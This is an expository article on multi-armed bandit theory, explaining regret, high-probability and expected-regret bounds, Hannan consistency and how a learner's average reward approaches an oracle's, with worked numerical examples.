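# Sublinear Regret with High Probability: When an Online Learner Matches an Oracle's Average Reward

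## The learner, the oracle and regret

Online learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that studies programs that make decisions one after another and improve from the results. In its simplest form, the program, called the learner, repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of actions and receives a reward after each choice. Some actions have higher average rewards than others, but the learner does not know which at the start. Theorists judge the learner by its regret, which is how much less reward it collects than an oracle that knows the best action from the beginning. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the regret per round shrinks towards zero and the learner's average reward approaches the oracle's. A guarantee of "sublinear regret with high probability" means that regret grows this slowly except with a small, stated probability.

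Most of the literature calls this the multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". According to Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*, the name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush moved from studying mice in a maze to studying how people chose between the two levers of a specially built machine. William Thompson had already raised the problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind, objecting that it was cruel to keep allocating treatments blindly as evidence about them came in. Websites now use bandit methods to choose headlines, adverts and prices.

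### One round at a time

Let K be the number of actions and T the number of rounds, called the horizon. Each round t, from 1 to T, runs as follows.

1. The learner chooses an action A_t. It may use everything it saw in earlier rounds, and it may also toss a coin of its own.
2. The environment returns a reward X_t = μ(A_t) + η_t. Here μ(a) is the mean reward of action a, a fixed number unknown to the learner, and η_t is noise that averages to zero whatever happened before.
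3. The learner observes X_t and nothing else.

The last step makes the problem hard. A doctor who prescribes one treatment learns how the patient did on it, but never how the same patient would have done on the other. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls this bandit feedback and contrasts it with investing, where someone who buys one stock can later look up how every other stock moved.

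The learner's choices do not change the rewards that actions will give later. For example, today's prescription does not make tomorrow's patient sicker. The learner may or may not know T in advance. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, call a learner that does not need to know T "anytime". Knowing T rarely makes a serious difference, because standard methods can adapt a learner built for a known T to work without it, with little increase in regret.

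The learner sees only the rewards of the actions it takes, so it has to use rounds on an action to learn about it. Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate the difficulty with a player who has pulled each of two levers five times and has ten pulls left. The left lever paid $0, $10, $0, $0 and $10, an average of $4, and the right paid $10 and then nothing, an average of $2. The left lever looks better, but one more $10 payout on the right would have made the averages equal. Pulling the right lever again, called exploration, would improve the estimate but probably cost money. Staying on the left, called exploitation, collects the apparently higher reward but risks never discovering a mistake. Every learner in this field compromises between the two.

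### Three kinds of regret

Total reward is a poor measure of a learner, because some problems simply pay more than others. The usual remedy is to subtract the total from that of an oracle, an imaginary player who knows every action's mean and always takes the best. Write μ⋆ for the largest mean. Over T rounds the oracle expects T·μ⋆, and no player who lacks advance knowledge of the noise can expect more. (Harder problems call for other oracles, which come later.)

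The gap of an action is how far its mean falls short of the best one:

Δ(a) = μ⋆ − μ(a).

The regret after T rounds adds up the gaps of the actions actually chosen:

R_T = Δ(A_1) + Δ(A_2) + … + Δ(A_T) = T·μ⋆ − [μ(A_1) + … + μ(A_T)].

No gap is negative, so R_T is never negative and never decreases from one round to the next. It is zero only if the learner has played only best actions. R_T is still random because the learner's choices depend on the random rewards it has seen.

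Realised regret replaces the means of the chosen actions with the rewards that came in:

realised regret = T·μ⋆ − (X_1 + … + X_T) = R_T − (η_1 + … + η_T).

Expected regret, E[R_T], is R_T averaged over the randomness in both the environment and the learner. Realised regret has the same expected value as R_T because the noise averages to zero in every round whatever the learner chose, but the two can be far apart in any single run.

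Names for these quantities vary in the literature. Slivkins calls R_T "regret", or "realized regret" when contrasting it with its expectation, even though it excludes the noise. Lattimore and Szepesvári use "regret" for the expectation, "pseudo-regret" for R_T, and "random regret" for the version with noise. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use "pseudo-regret" for the expectation. A theorem about "regret" can therefore concern either single runs or an average over runs, and the reader has to check its definitions to know which.

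Almost every proof in the field starts by regrouping the sum. Let N_T(a) be the number of times the learner played action a in the first T rounds. Each play of a adds Δ(a) to the regret, so collecting equal terms gives

R_T = Σ_a Δ(a) · N_T(a),

where the sum runs over all actions. Taking expectations on both sides gives the same formula for expected regret, with the expected number of plays in place of N_T(a). Lattimore and Szepesvári could not pin down where this decomposition first appeared, but found it in a 1985 paper by Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins.

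The formula lets us bound regret by bounding how often the learner plays each inferior action. Each play adds that action's gap to the regret, so with gaps of 0.1 and 0.4, four plays of the nearly-best action add as much regret as one play of the bad one. Best actions have gap zero, so playing them adds no regret.

### Ten rounds with two actions

Suppose there are two actions, A with mean reward 0.6 and B with mean reward 0.5, and every reward is either 1 or 0. On average, A then gives a reward of 1 in 60% of its plays and B in 50%. The gap of B is the difference between the two means, 0.1.

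The learner below follows a rule from Robbins (1952), *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*. It reserves a sparse set of rounds for A and another for B, and in all other rounds it picks the action with the higher average reward so far. Here, the rounds reserved for A are the square numbers (1, 4, 9, 16, …), and those for B come directly after them (2, 5, 10, 17, …). The rewards are invented.

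| Round | Action | Reason | Reward | Gap | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | reserved | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 2 | B | reserved | 1 | 0.1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | B | higher average (1 against 0) | 1 | 0.1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | A | reserved | 1 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 5 | B | reserved | 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 6 | B | higher average (2/3 against 1/2) | 1 | 0.1 | +0.5 |
| 7 | B | higher average (3/4 against 1/2) | 1 | 0.1 | +0.5 |
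| 8 | B | higher average (4/5 against 1/2) | 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 9 | A | reserved | 1 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 10 | B | reserved | 1 | 0.1 | +0.5 |
| Total | | | 7 | 0.7 | +1.7 |

The learner played B seven times, so its regret is 7 × 0.1 = 0.7. This is the highest regret the rule allows over ten rounds, since three of them always go to A. Yet the learner collected a total reward of 7, while the oracle's expected total is 10 × 0.6 = 6. Realised regret is therefore 6 − 7 = −1, which equals regret minus noise, 0.7 − 1.7. The learner beat the oracle's expected total by luck, despite playing the wrong action in most rounds. After round 10 the average reward of B is 5/7 and that of A is 2/3, so the learner still favours B and will play it in the next unreserved round.

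Luck of this size is common. An oracle that plays A ten times has zero regret in every run, but it collects more than 6 in about 38% of runs and less than 6 in about 37%, so its realised regret is negative about as often as positive. This is the argument for leaving the noise out when measuring how well a learner chooses. Someone who depends on the rewards may reasonably care about the noise too.

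### Linear and sublinear growth

Ten rounds are too few to judge a learner well, so theoretical results describe how R_T behaves as T grows, using standard notation. A quantity f(T) is O(g(T)) if it stays below c·g(T) for some constant c once T is large. It is o(g(T)) if the ratio f(T)/g(T) tends to zero. For example, 0.1·T is O(T) but not o(T), while 50·√T is O(√T) and therefore o(T). Regret is called sublinear if it is o(T), meaning that the average regret, R_T/T, tends to zero.

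The shorthand omits constants, which can matter a good deal. For example, 50·√T exceeds 0.1·T until round 250,000. The failure probability, δ, is the largest probability with which a stated bound may be broken. A bound with δ = 0.05 holds in at least 95% of runs, as the next section explains more precisely.

The simplest way to get linear regret is to play the same suboptimal action a every round, in which case the decomposition gives R_T = Δ(a)·T. In the example above, a learner that always plays B has a regret of 0.1 per round, or 100 over a thousand rounds.

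Choosing at random forever does little better. The learner plays each of the K actions T/K times on average, so expected regret is T times the average of all the gaps. With two actions, this is half the gap times T, or 0.05·T in the example. Strict alternation gives the same regret. Robbins calculated this loss for two coins that pay a dollar for each head. In the worst case, one coin always lands heads and the other never does, so a player who alternates or picks a coin at random earns on average 50 cents less per toss than one who always tosses the better coin.

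Reacting to the results is not enough either. Robbins also analysed a player who keeps the same coin after a head and switches after a tail. If A and B have means 0.6 and 0.5, the player leaves A after 40% of its plays and B after 50%, so in the long run they spend 5/9 of the rounds on A and 4/9 on B. They lose 0.044 per round, slightly less than with random choice. Over all possible pairs of coins, the worst loss is 17.2 cents per toss, well below 50 cents, but regret still grows linearly.

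A learner that remembers everything can also fail. The "follow-the-leader" rule, which Lattimore and Szepesvári set as an exercise with the same two means, tries each action once and then always plays the one with the higher average reward. If A gives a reward of 0 on its single trial and B gives 1, A's average stays at 0 while B's stays above 0, so the learner never plays A again. This happens with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the regret in such a run is 0.1·(T − 1). Expected regret is therefore at least 0.02·(T − 1), which is linear in T, although the learner does well in many runs.

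Robbins's reserved rounds prevent that kind of lock-in. They never stop, so the average reward of each action converges to its true mean, and from some round on the action with the higher average is the better one. They also become rarer. In the example, only about √T of the first T rounds are reserved for B, and they lose about 0.1·√T in reward, which is o(T). Robbins stated the result for any two reward distributions that have means. The average reward converges to the larger mean with probability one, and its expected value converges to the same limit. The argument does not establish how many rounds the learner needs before it can trust the higher average, and most of the later theory is an attempt to supply that number.

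### Robbins and Hannan

Robbins first presented these ideas in a lecture in Auburn, Alabama, in November 1951. Statisticians at the time mostly fixed the size and composition of their samples before an experiment began, and Robbins argued for letting both depend on the observations. In the same lecture, he asked whether there are rules under which the average loss per toss tends to zero for every pair of coins. He wrote of a loss "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs" and did not use the word regret, though Lattimore and Szepesvári credit the paper with introducing the notion. He also asked a harder question, which rule minimizes the worst-case loss after n tosses, and left it open. Lai and Siegmund (2018), in *Herbert Robbins*, describe the reserved-rounds rule as the prototype for a class of methods that control engineers call "certainty equivalence control with forcing".

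A second line of work began with James Hannan, who had studied under Robbins at Chapel Hill. Hannan's 1957 paper concerns a repeated game against an opponent. The player knows the table of payoffs and sees each move the opponent makes, which is more than a bandit learner sees, but the opponent's moves need not follow any probability distribution. Hannan compared the player's payoff with that of the best reply to the overall frequencies of the opponent's moves. Game theorists now call a strategy Hannan-consistent if, in the long run, the player has no regret for not having played any one action constantly (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1999, *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*). According to Gilliland's *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision*, the average regret of Hannan's strategies is of order 1/√n after n plays, whatever the opponent does, so the total regret is of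 order √n.

For decades, few people outside Hannan's circle knew the details of his results. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, suggest that this was partly because of his cryptic style and notation, and report that computer scientists working on online learning rediscovered the results in the 1990s.

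## What "sublinear with high probability" means

A learner has sublinear regret with high probability on a given problem if, for every failure probability δ between 0 and 1, there is a bound B(T, δ) with two properties:

1. For every horizon T, R_T ≤ B(T, δ) with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. For fixed δ, B(T, δ)/T tends to zero as T grows.

Suppose B(T, δ) = 10·√(T·ln(1/δ)), where ln is the natural logarithm. With δ = 0.05, regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 1,731, or 0.17 per round, in at least 95% of runs. After a million rounds the bound rises to 17,308 but falls to 0.017 per round. The 95% refers to repeated runs on the same problem, and the bound does not limit regret in the remaining runs.

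The definition requires a sublinear bound for every δ, and a learner can have one for some δ but not others. For example, suppose a learner makes one random draw before it starts, then plays the best action forever with probability 0.99 and an action with gap Δ forever with probability 0.01. (It would have to know the best action, so it serves only as a test of the definition.) Regret is zero in 99% of runs, so B = 0 is a valid bound for δ ≥ 0.01. For a smaller δ, a valid bound must cover some of the bad runs, so it must be at least Δ·T, which is linear, and the learner fails the definition. Follow-the-leader fails for the same reason, since it locks on to the worse action in at least 20% of runs in the earlier example.

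### What the learner knows and how far the bound reaches

Published theorems differ from this definition and from each other in what the learner knows in advance and how many situations a single bound covers.

Many learners need δ as an input. Lattimore and Szepesvári stress the difference between a single algorithm that satisfies a bound at every δ simultaneously and one that requires the user to fix δ before the first round, so that each choice gives a different algorithm. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, describes a learner of the second kind for finitely many actions. Its regret stays below a constant with probability 1 − δ however long it plays, but only for the δ it received at the start. The imaginary learner above shows how weak such a guarantee can be by itself. If we replace its 0.01 by δ, then for every δ there is a learner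 that has zero regret with probability 1 − δ but linear expected regret.

Theorems also differ in which horizons they cover. Some bound the regret of a learner built for one known T, and only at the end of round T. For an anytime learner, a theorem may bound R_T for each T separately, as in the definition above, or for all T at once, which is called a time-uniform bound. With separate bounds at δ = 0.05, 5% of runs may exceed the bound at round 1,000 and a different 5% at round 2,000, so far more than 5% may exceed it at some point over a long period. With a time-uniform bound, the same 95% of runs stay below it in every round.

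If one learner has a separate bound at every δ, it also has a time-uniform bound. In round t, we can use the bound with failure probability δ/(t(t + 1)). These probabilities sum to δ over all rounds, so by the union bound, the chance that any of the bounds fails is at most δ. This change adds only about 2·ln t to the logarithm if B depends on δ through ln(1/δ), but it multiplies B by roughly t² if B grows like 1/δ, which makes the bound useless.

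Bounds also differ in whether they depend on the gaps between the actions' mean rewards. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi analyse UCB, a learner that computes an upper confidence bound for each action's mean and plays the action with the highest bound. With two actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and one choice of UCB's tuning parameter, their theorem limits expected regret to (6/Δ)·ln T + 3, where Δ is the gap and T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds and a gap of 0.1, this is about 830. For a gap of 0.001 it is about 83,000, although a learner that always played the worse action would have an expected regret of only 1,000. Such a bound is sublinear in T on each problem, but no single T is large enough to make it informative on all of them.

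A gap-free bound holds for every problem in a stated class and must grow faster than a gap-dependent one. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that for every learner there is a problem with rewards of 0 and 1 on which expected regret is at least √(TK)/20. A learner can achieve logarithmic regret on each problem separately, but no single logarithmic bound holds for all of them.

### The bare definition is a statement about limits

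A learner that does not depend on δ or T has sublinear regret with high probability exactly when its average regret R_T/T tends to zero in probability. That is, for every ε > 0, the chance that R_T/T exceeds ε tends to zero as T grows.

Suppose first that the bounds B(T, δ) exist, and fix ε and δ. Since B(T, δ)/T tends to zero, B(T, δ) is below ε·T for all large enough T. For those T, regret can exceed ε·T only if it exceeds B(T, δ), which happens with probability at most δ. This holds for every δ, so the probability that R_T/T exceeds ε tends to zero.

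For the other direction, suppose R_T/T tends to zero in probability. Let B(T, δ) be the (1 − δ)-quantile of regret, the smallest number that R_T stays at or below with probability at least 1 − δ. This B satisfies the first property by definition. For any ε > 0, the probability that R_T exceeds ε·T is eventually below δ, and from then on B(T, δ) is at most ε·T. So B(T, δ)/T tends to zero.

If no gap exceeds some number D, both statements are also equivalent to expected average regret tending to zero. Average regret is then never more than D, so splitting the runs at ε gives

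E[R_T/T] ≤ ε + D · P(R_T/T > ε).

The last term vanishes as T grows, and ε can be as small as we like. Conversely, average regret is never negative, so it exceeds ε with probability at most E[R_T/T]/ε, which tends to zero if the expectation does. With finitely many actions the largest gap is finite, so the equivalence holds on any one problem. It can fail with infinitely many actions. For example, a learner's first action could have gap 2 with probability 1/2, gap 4 with probability 1/4, gap 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, after which it plays the best action forever. Its average regret tends to zero in every run, but its expected regret is infinite from the first round.

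The bare definition is therefore easy to meet. Robbins's rule with reserved rounds, from 1952, already satisfies it for any two reward distributions with finite means, because its average reward converges to the larger mean with probability one. In this case B is a quantile that nobody can compute without knowing the reward distributions. Lattimore and Szepesvári call sublinear expected regret on every problem a relatively weak objective and name two stronger ones. One is a bound C·T^p, with the same C and the same p < 1 for every problem in the class. The other is a bound C(problem)·f(T), which separates the difficulty of the problem from the growth over time. A regret theorem adds an explicit rate in T and an explicit dependence on δ to the bare definition, and most of the difficulty in proving one is in establishing these.

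### From expected regret to single runs

The dependence on δ determines how much a bound weakens when it is converted between expected regret and regret in a single run. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey, notes that a bound on expected regret does not show how regret is concentrated around its expectation. For example, with a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the learner that errs forever with probability 0.01 has an expected regret of 1,000. A learner that loses exactly 1,000 in every run has the same expected regret, but the first learner loses 100,000 in one run in a hundred.

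Markov's inequality extracts what it can from the expectation alone. If R_T is never negative and has expected value at most E, then

P(R_T ≥ E/δ) ≤ δ,

since a larger share of runs at or above E/δ would by itself push the average over E. So a bound E on expected regret gives a high-probability bound B = E/δ. This keeps the rate in T but pays heavily for confidence. With E = 1,000 after a million rounds and gaps of at most 1, the bound is 100,000 for δ = 0.01. For δ = 0.001 it is a million, which is the most that any learner could lose. If B grew like √(ln(1/δ)) instead, the same step from 0.01 to 0.001 would raise it by only 22%.

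Markov's inequality cannot be improved without further information, because a learner whose regret is E/δ with probability δ and zero otherwise attains it exactly. Learners designed for low expected regret can come close to this case. *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (2026) considers K actions, A of which share the highest mean. The best achievable expected regret is then of order √T·(K − A)/K, up to logarithmic factors, which shrinks as A grows. However, any learner that comes near this rate on all such problems has, on some problem, regret of order √T with probability of order (K − A)/K, again up to logarithmic factors. With 90 best actions out of 100, expected regret is of order √T/10, but on that problem regret is of order √T in something like one run in ten. Markov's inequality with δ = (K − A)/K gives a bound of the same order, so it is loose there by at most constant and logarithmic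 factors.

Markov's inequality applies to R_T because R_T is never negative, but it doesn't apply to realised regret, which can be. The oracle from the ten-round example has an expected realised regret of zero, so the inequality would imply that its realised regret is never positive, yet it is positive in about 37% of runs. The same mistake can cause larger errors when an opponent sets the rewards and regret compares the learner with the best single action in hindsight. This regret can also be negative, because a learner that switches actions at the right moment can beat every single action. Lattimore and Szepesvári show that Exp3, a standard learner for this setting, has expected regret of order √T, but that for long horizons there are reward sequences on which its regret is at least T/4 with probability above 1/131. The average remains small because large negative regret in other runs offsets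 these losses.

Running several copies of a learner can reduce how much the regret bound grows as the allowed failure probability δ shrinks. By Markov's inequality, a learner with expected regret at most E has regret at most 2E with probability at least 1/2. *Upper Confidence Bounds for Combining Stochastic Bandits* (2020) runs M copies of the learner. With probability at least 1 − 1/2^M, at least one copy has regret at most 2E, so ten copies are enough for δ = 0.001. The number of copies needed grows like log(1/δ), which replaces the factor 1/δ that Markov's inequality gives for a single copy. Since nobody knows which copy has low regret, a further learner has to choose among them while they run, which adds regret of its own.

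### From single runs to expected regret

The opposite conversion is cheaper when gaps are at most 1, because R_T can then never exceed T. Suppose that R_T ≤ B(T, δ) with probability at least 1 − δ for one particular δ. Runs that respect the bound contribute at most B(T, δ) to the expected value. The others lose at most T each and have total probability at most δ, so

E[R_T] ≤ B(T, δ) + δ·T.

With δ = 1/T, the last term is at most 1, which is why many papers choose this value. If B is of order √(T·ln(1/δ)), expected regret is then of order √(T·ln T). For a fixed δ such as 0.05, the term δ·T is linear in T, so the inequality does not show that expected regret is sublinear.

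The choice δ = 1/T requires the learner to know T. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, remove this requirement by restarting the learner. They study problems in which actions also change the state of the environment, where most existing theorems are high-probability bounds for a learner built for one horizon, but their method applies more generally. It divides time into epochs, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of an epoch of length L, it discards all data and starts a fresh learner built for horizon L with δ = 1/√L. Expected regret in that epoch is at most B(L, 1/√L) + √L. If this is at most c·√L, summing over epochs gives a geometric series, so expected regret after T rounds is below 3.5·c·√T for every T. Discarding data is wasteful in practice, but it increases the bound by only a constant factor.

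The conversion to a bound on expected regret is sharper when a single learner has a guarantee at every δ. Suppose that, for every δ, R_T ≤ a + b·ln(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting δ = e^(−x) shows that regret exceeds a + b·x with probability at most e^(−x). The integral of e^(−x) from zero to infinity is 1, so the average excess over a is at most b, and E[R_T] ≤ a + b.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give both kinds of bound for Exp3.P, a modification of Exp3, with K actions and rewards between 0 and 1 that an opponent sets. If the user supplies δ, regret is at most

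5.15·√(TK·ln(K/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. With another tuning that ignores δ, regret is at most

5.15·√(TK·ln K) + √(TK/ln K)·ln(1/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ, for every δ. Take ten actions and a million rounds. Integrating the bound that holds for every δ limits expected regret to about 26,800. The version with δ as an input gives about 65,400 with δ = 1/T, and no other choice of δ brings it below 49,000. The convenience of one tuning for every δ has a small cost at very small δ, where ln(1/δ) outgrows its square root.

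### Hannan consistency

Each of these statements concerns a single horizon. Someone who lets a learner run indefinitely may want to know whether the average regret R_T/T tends to zero in the run they get. A learner is Hannan-consistent if this happens with probability one. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári treat Hannan consistency as the "bare minimum" for a learner, but it is strictly stronger than the definition at the start of this section.

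To see the difference, consider a learner that divides time into blocks, where block k has 2^k rounds. With probability 1/k, independently of the other blocks, it plays an action with gap Δ for all of block k. Otherwise it plays the best action for the whole block. (Again, it would have to know which is which.) Its expected average regret is Δ times the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, weighted by block length. This is about 0.116·Δ after ten blocks (2,046 rounds) and 0.053·Δ after twenty (about two million rounds). The expected average regret tends to zero, so the learner has sublinear regret with high probability.

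The mistakes nevertheless never stop. The probability that the learner makes no mistake in blocks m + 1 to n is

(1 − 1/(m + 1)) · (1 − 1/(m + 2)) · … · (1 − 1/n) = m/n,

because neighbouring numerators and denominators cancel. There is thus an even chance of at least one bad block between block 21 and block 40, and another even chance between block 41 and block 80. As n grows, m/n tends to zero, so with probability one there is another bad block after every block m. A bad block k adds Δ·2^k to regret, and only 2^(k+1) − 2 rounds have passed when it ends, so average regret is then above Δ/2. In practically every run, average regret returns above Δ/2 infinitely often, even though at any given late round it is very probably small.

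Time-uniform bounds rule this out. If a single learner has a time-uniform bound for every δ, with B(T, δ)/T tending to zero, then its average regret tends to zero with probability at least 1 − δ for every δ, and hence with probability one. The converse also holds. If a learner is Hannan-consistent, then for each ε the chance that average regret exceeds ε in any round after round T tends to zero as T grows. Suppose gaps are at most 1, so that R_T ≤ T always holds and B = T is a valid bound. We can lower this bound to T/2 from a round after which T/2 fails with probability at most δ/2, then to T/3 from a later round after which T/3 fails with probability at most δ/4, and so on. The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so the resulting sublinear bound holds in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Hannan consistency is therefore the time-uniform form of the bare definition.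 The block learner has a sublinear bound at each horizon separately, but no time-uniform one for any δ below 1.

The usual proof of Hannan consistency uses the Borel–Cantelli lemma. If the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. This holds because the sum is the expected number of events that happen, and a count with a finite average is finite with probability one. For a learner with a bound at every δ, we can take δ = 1/T² in round T. These values have a finite sum, so in almost every run R_T ≤ B(T, 1/T²) from some round on. If B depends on δ through a logarithm, then ln(1/δ) = 2 ln T, and average regret tends to zero.

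*Refined Approachability Algorithms and Application to Regret Minimization with Global Costs* (Kwon, 2021) states one guarantee in all three forms. In the simplest case, the learner picks one of K actions in each of T rounds, an opponent sets payoffs between −1 and 1, and the learner then sees the payoffs of all actions. Expected regret is at most 4·√(T·ln K). With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most that amount plus 2·√(2T·ln(1/δ)). With probability one, average regret is at most zero in the limit (it can be negative here). With ten actions, the high-probability bound is exactly twice the bound on expected regret for δ = 0.01 and three times that bound for δ = 10⁻⁸.

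*Online Learning* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) remarks that bounds on expected regret, even with Markov's inequality, prove convergence in expectation or in probability but not with probability one. For R_T as defined here, however, a fast enough rate does give convergence with probability one. Suppose that a single anytime learner has expected regret at most C·T^p for every T, with p < 1. By Markov's inequality, for any ε > 0, the probability that regret exceeds ε·T at T = 2^k is at most (C/ε)·2^(−(1−p)k). These probabilities have a finite sum over k, so with probability one, regret exceeds ε·T at only finitely many of the rounds 2, 4, 8, …. Regret never decreases, so between two such rounds the average regret is at most twice its value at the later one, and the learner is therefore Hannan-consistent. The argument fails for the block learner because its expected average regret falls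 only like 1/k after k blocks, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite.

*Algorithms for Linear Bandits on Polyhedral Sets* (2015) proves a rate with probability one. Its learners explore on a fixed schedule and otherwise play the action that looks best. By Borel–Cantelli, they choose a wrong action in only finitely many exploitation phases, so regret is of order log² T, or slightly less, in almost every run. The paper calls this guarantee stronger than a high-confidence bound. That is true in the limit, but the constant that covers early mistakes varies from run to run, and the theorem does not bound it. For a user who plans to stop after 10,000 rounds, a bound with an explicit failure probability δ is more informative.

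## Why the learner's average reward approaches the oracle's

A regret bound limits what the learner loses through its choices, but the person running it sees only the rewards that come in. The formula for realised regret connects the two. Dividing it by T and rearranging gives

(X_1 + … + X_T)/T = μ⋆ − R_T/T + (η_1 + … + η_T)/T.

In every run, the learner's average reward exactly equals the oracle's expected average reward, minus the average regret, plus the average noise. In the ten-round example, 0.7 = 0.6 − 0.07 + 0.17.

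Sublinear regret makes R_T/T vanish. The noise term vanishes however well or badly the learner plays, because positive and negative errors cancel. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, write the same identity for totals and bound what they call the "genuine noise". If the noise is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

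P(η_1 + … + η_T ≥ x) ≤ exp(−x²/(2σ²T)),

and the same bound holds for a total of −x or lower. (The next section derives such inequalities and explains why they survive the learner's choosing its own data.) Setting each of the two probabilities to δ/2 and solving for x shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average noise lies within

σ·√(2 ln(2/δ)/T)

of zero.

### How many rounds it takes

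Take a learner with R_T ≤ 20√T with probability at least 0.95, and noise with σ = 1. For δ = 0.05 the noise bound is 2.716/√T. When both bounds hold, the learner's average reward falls short of μ⋆ by at most

20/√T + 2.716/√T = 22.716/√T.

Each bound fails in at most 5% of runs, so by the union bound both hold in at least 90%. Proving each bound at δ = 0.025 instead gives at least 95% overall, but raises the noise part to 2.960/√T and the regret part by an amount that depends on the theorem.

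The shortfall is at most 0.227 after 10,000 rounds and 0.023 after a million. This bound falls to 0.01 when √T = 2,272, which means T is about 5.2 million rounds. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

Regret makes up 88% of this bound, but for a learner with much lower regret, the noise dominates. If regret after a million rounds were 830, about the earlier UCB bound on expected regret for a gap of 0.1, average regret per round would be 0.0008 and the noise bound would be 0.0027. Simchi-Levi and colleagues note more generally that the noise is negligible compared with regret well above √T, but not compared with smaller regret. Once regret is that small, further improvements in the learner's choices are hard to see in the rewards of a single run.

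The identity also lets us estimate μ⋆, which nobody observes. Regret is never negative, so the learner's average reward exceeds μ⋆ only through noise. After 10,000 rounds, with probability at least 90%, μ⋆ is at most 0.027 below the learner's average reward and at most 0.227 above it.

So far we have compared the learner with the oracle's expected average reward. If an actual oracle played alongside and we compared their total rewards, the oracle's rewards would also be noisy. This adds a second noise term of 2.716/√T, which raises the bound to 25.432/√T. The bound is then 0.254 after 10,000 rounds and takes about 6.5 million rounds to fall to 0.01. The guarantee covers 85% of runs because three bounds can now fail. If the oracle's noise is independent of the learner's, we can get a tighter bound by treating the difference between the two totals as a single sum with scale √2·σ. The shortfall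 is then at most 23.841/√T in at least 90% of runs.

The average reward converges in the same sense as the average regret. For any ε > 0, the average noise exceeds ε in size with probability at most 2·exp(−ε²T/(2σ²)). These probabilities have a finite sum over T, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the average noise tends to zero with probability one. A Hannan-consistent learner's average reward therefore converges to μ⋆ with probability one. If a learner meets only the bare definition, its average reward is very probably close to μ⋆ at any given late round, but it may repeatedly drop away, as the block learner's does above.

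### How slow sublinear growth can be

The definition requires only that R_T/T tends to zero. The table shows average regret for four growth rates, each with a constant of 1.

| Regret | Average regret after 10,000 rounds | After a million rounds | Rounds until it is 0.01 | Rounds until it is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln T | 0.0009 | 0.00001 | 647 | 9,118 |
| √T | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 1 million |
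| T^(2/3) | 0.046 | 0.01 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| T/ln T | 0.109 | 0.072 | about 10^43 | about 10^434 |

The T^(2/3) row corresponds to a natural first attempt, the Explore-first learner that Slivkins analyses. It plays each action N times and then commits to the one with the highest average reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, exploration adds at most about N per action to the regret. Each later round adds up to about √(ln T/N), the error in the averages. The total is smallest when these two contributions balance, at N of order T^(2/3)·(ln T)^(1/3), which gives regret of the same order. Spreading the exploration over the whole run, so that the learner has explored about t^(2/3) times by round t, gives the same rate without a very poor opening phase.

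Slower rates also occur in current research. Huang and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Driven Exploration for a Class of … Reinforcement Learning Problems*, study a controller that steers a randomly moving quantity without knowing how it responds. They prove regret of order N^(3/4) after N attempts, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the best known result for methods that do not estimate the system's parameters. They write that such a bound yields "an almost oracle performance in the long run". With a constant of 1 and ignoring the logarithmic factors, average regret would reach 0.01 after 100 million attempts.

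The regret in the last row is sublinear, but the average regret falls very slowly. Halving it requires squaring the number of rounds, so no feasible amount of further play reduces it much. The block learner's expected regret is of this order.

### Losses that never stop

Average regret can vanish while total regret grows without limit, and for most learners it must. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, give a short proof of a classical lower bound that goes back to Lai and Robbins. It covers every learner whose expected regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem. For rewards of 0 and 1, such a learner must in the long run play an action with mean p at least about ln T/kl(p, μ⋆) times on average, where

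kl(p, q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

measures how hard it is to tell the two means apart. For means of 0.6 and 0.5, kl(0.5, 0.6) is 0.0204. The worse action then needs about 49·ln T plays, and expected regret grows like 4.9·ln T, or roughly 11 for every tenfold increase in the number of rounds.

Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, show why the learner must keep trying both actions. Suppose A has mean reward 0.6 and B has mean reward 0.5, and in 90% of runs the learner plays B at most ten times, ever. If B's mean were 0.7 instead, each play of B would multiply the probability of the observed history by at least 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, the factor when the reward is 0. So at least 0.9 × 0.6^10, or 0.5%, of runs would still contain at most ten plays of B, although B would now be the better action. Those runs would lose 0.1 in almost every round, so expected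 regret would be linear. A learner with sublinear expected regret on every such problem must therefore play both actions infinitely often with probability one, and each play of the worse action adds the same gap to its total regret.

This argument has two exceptions. According to Garivier and colleagues, a learner that knows μ⋆ in advance can keep its regret bounded for ever, even if it does not know the gaps. The second exception is the learner of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues described earlier, whose constant bound may fail with probability δ.

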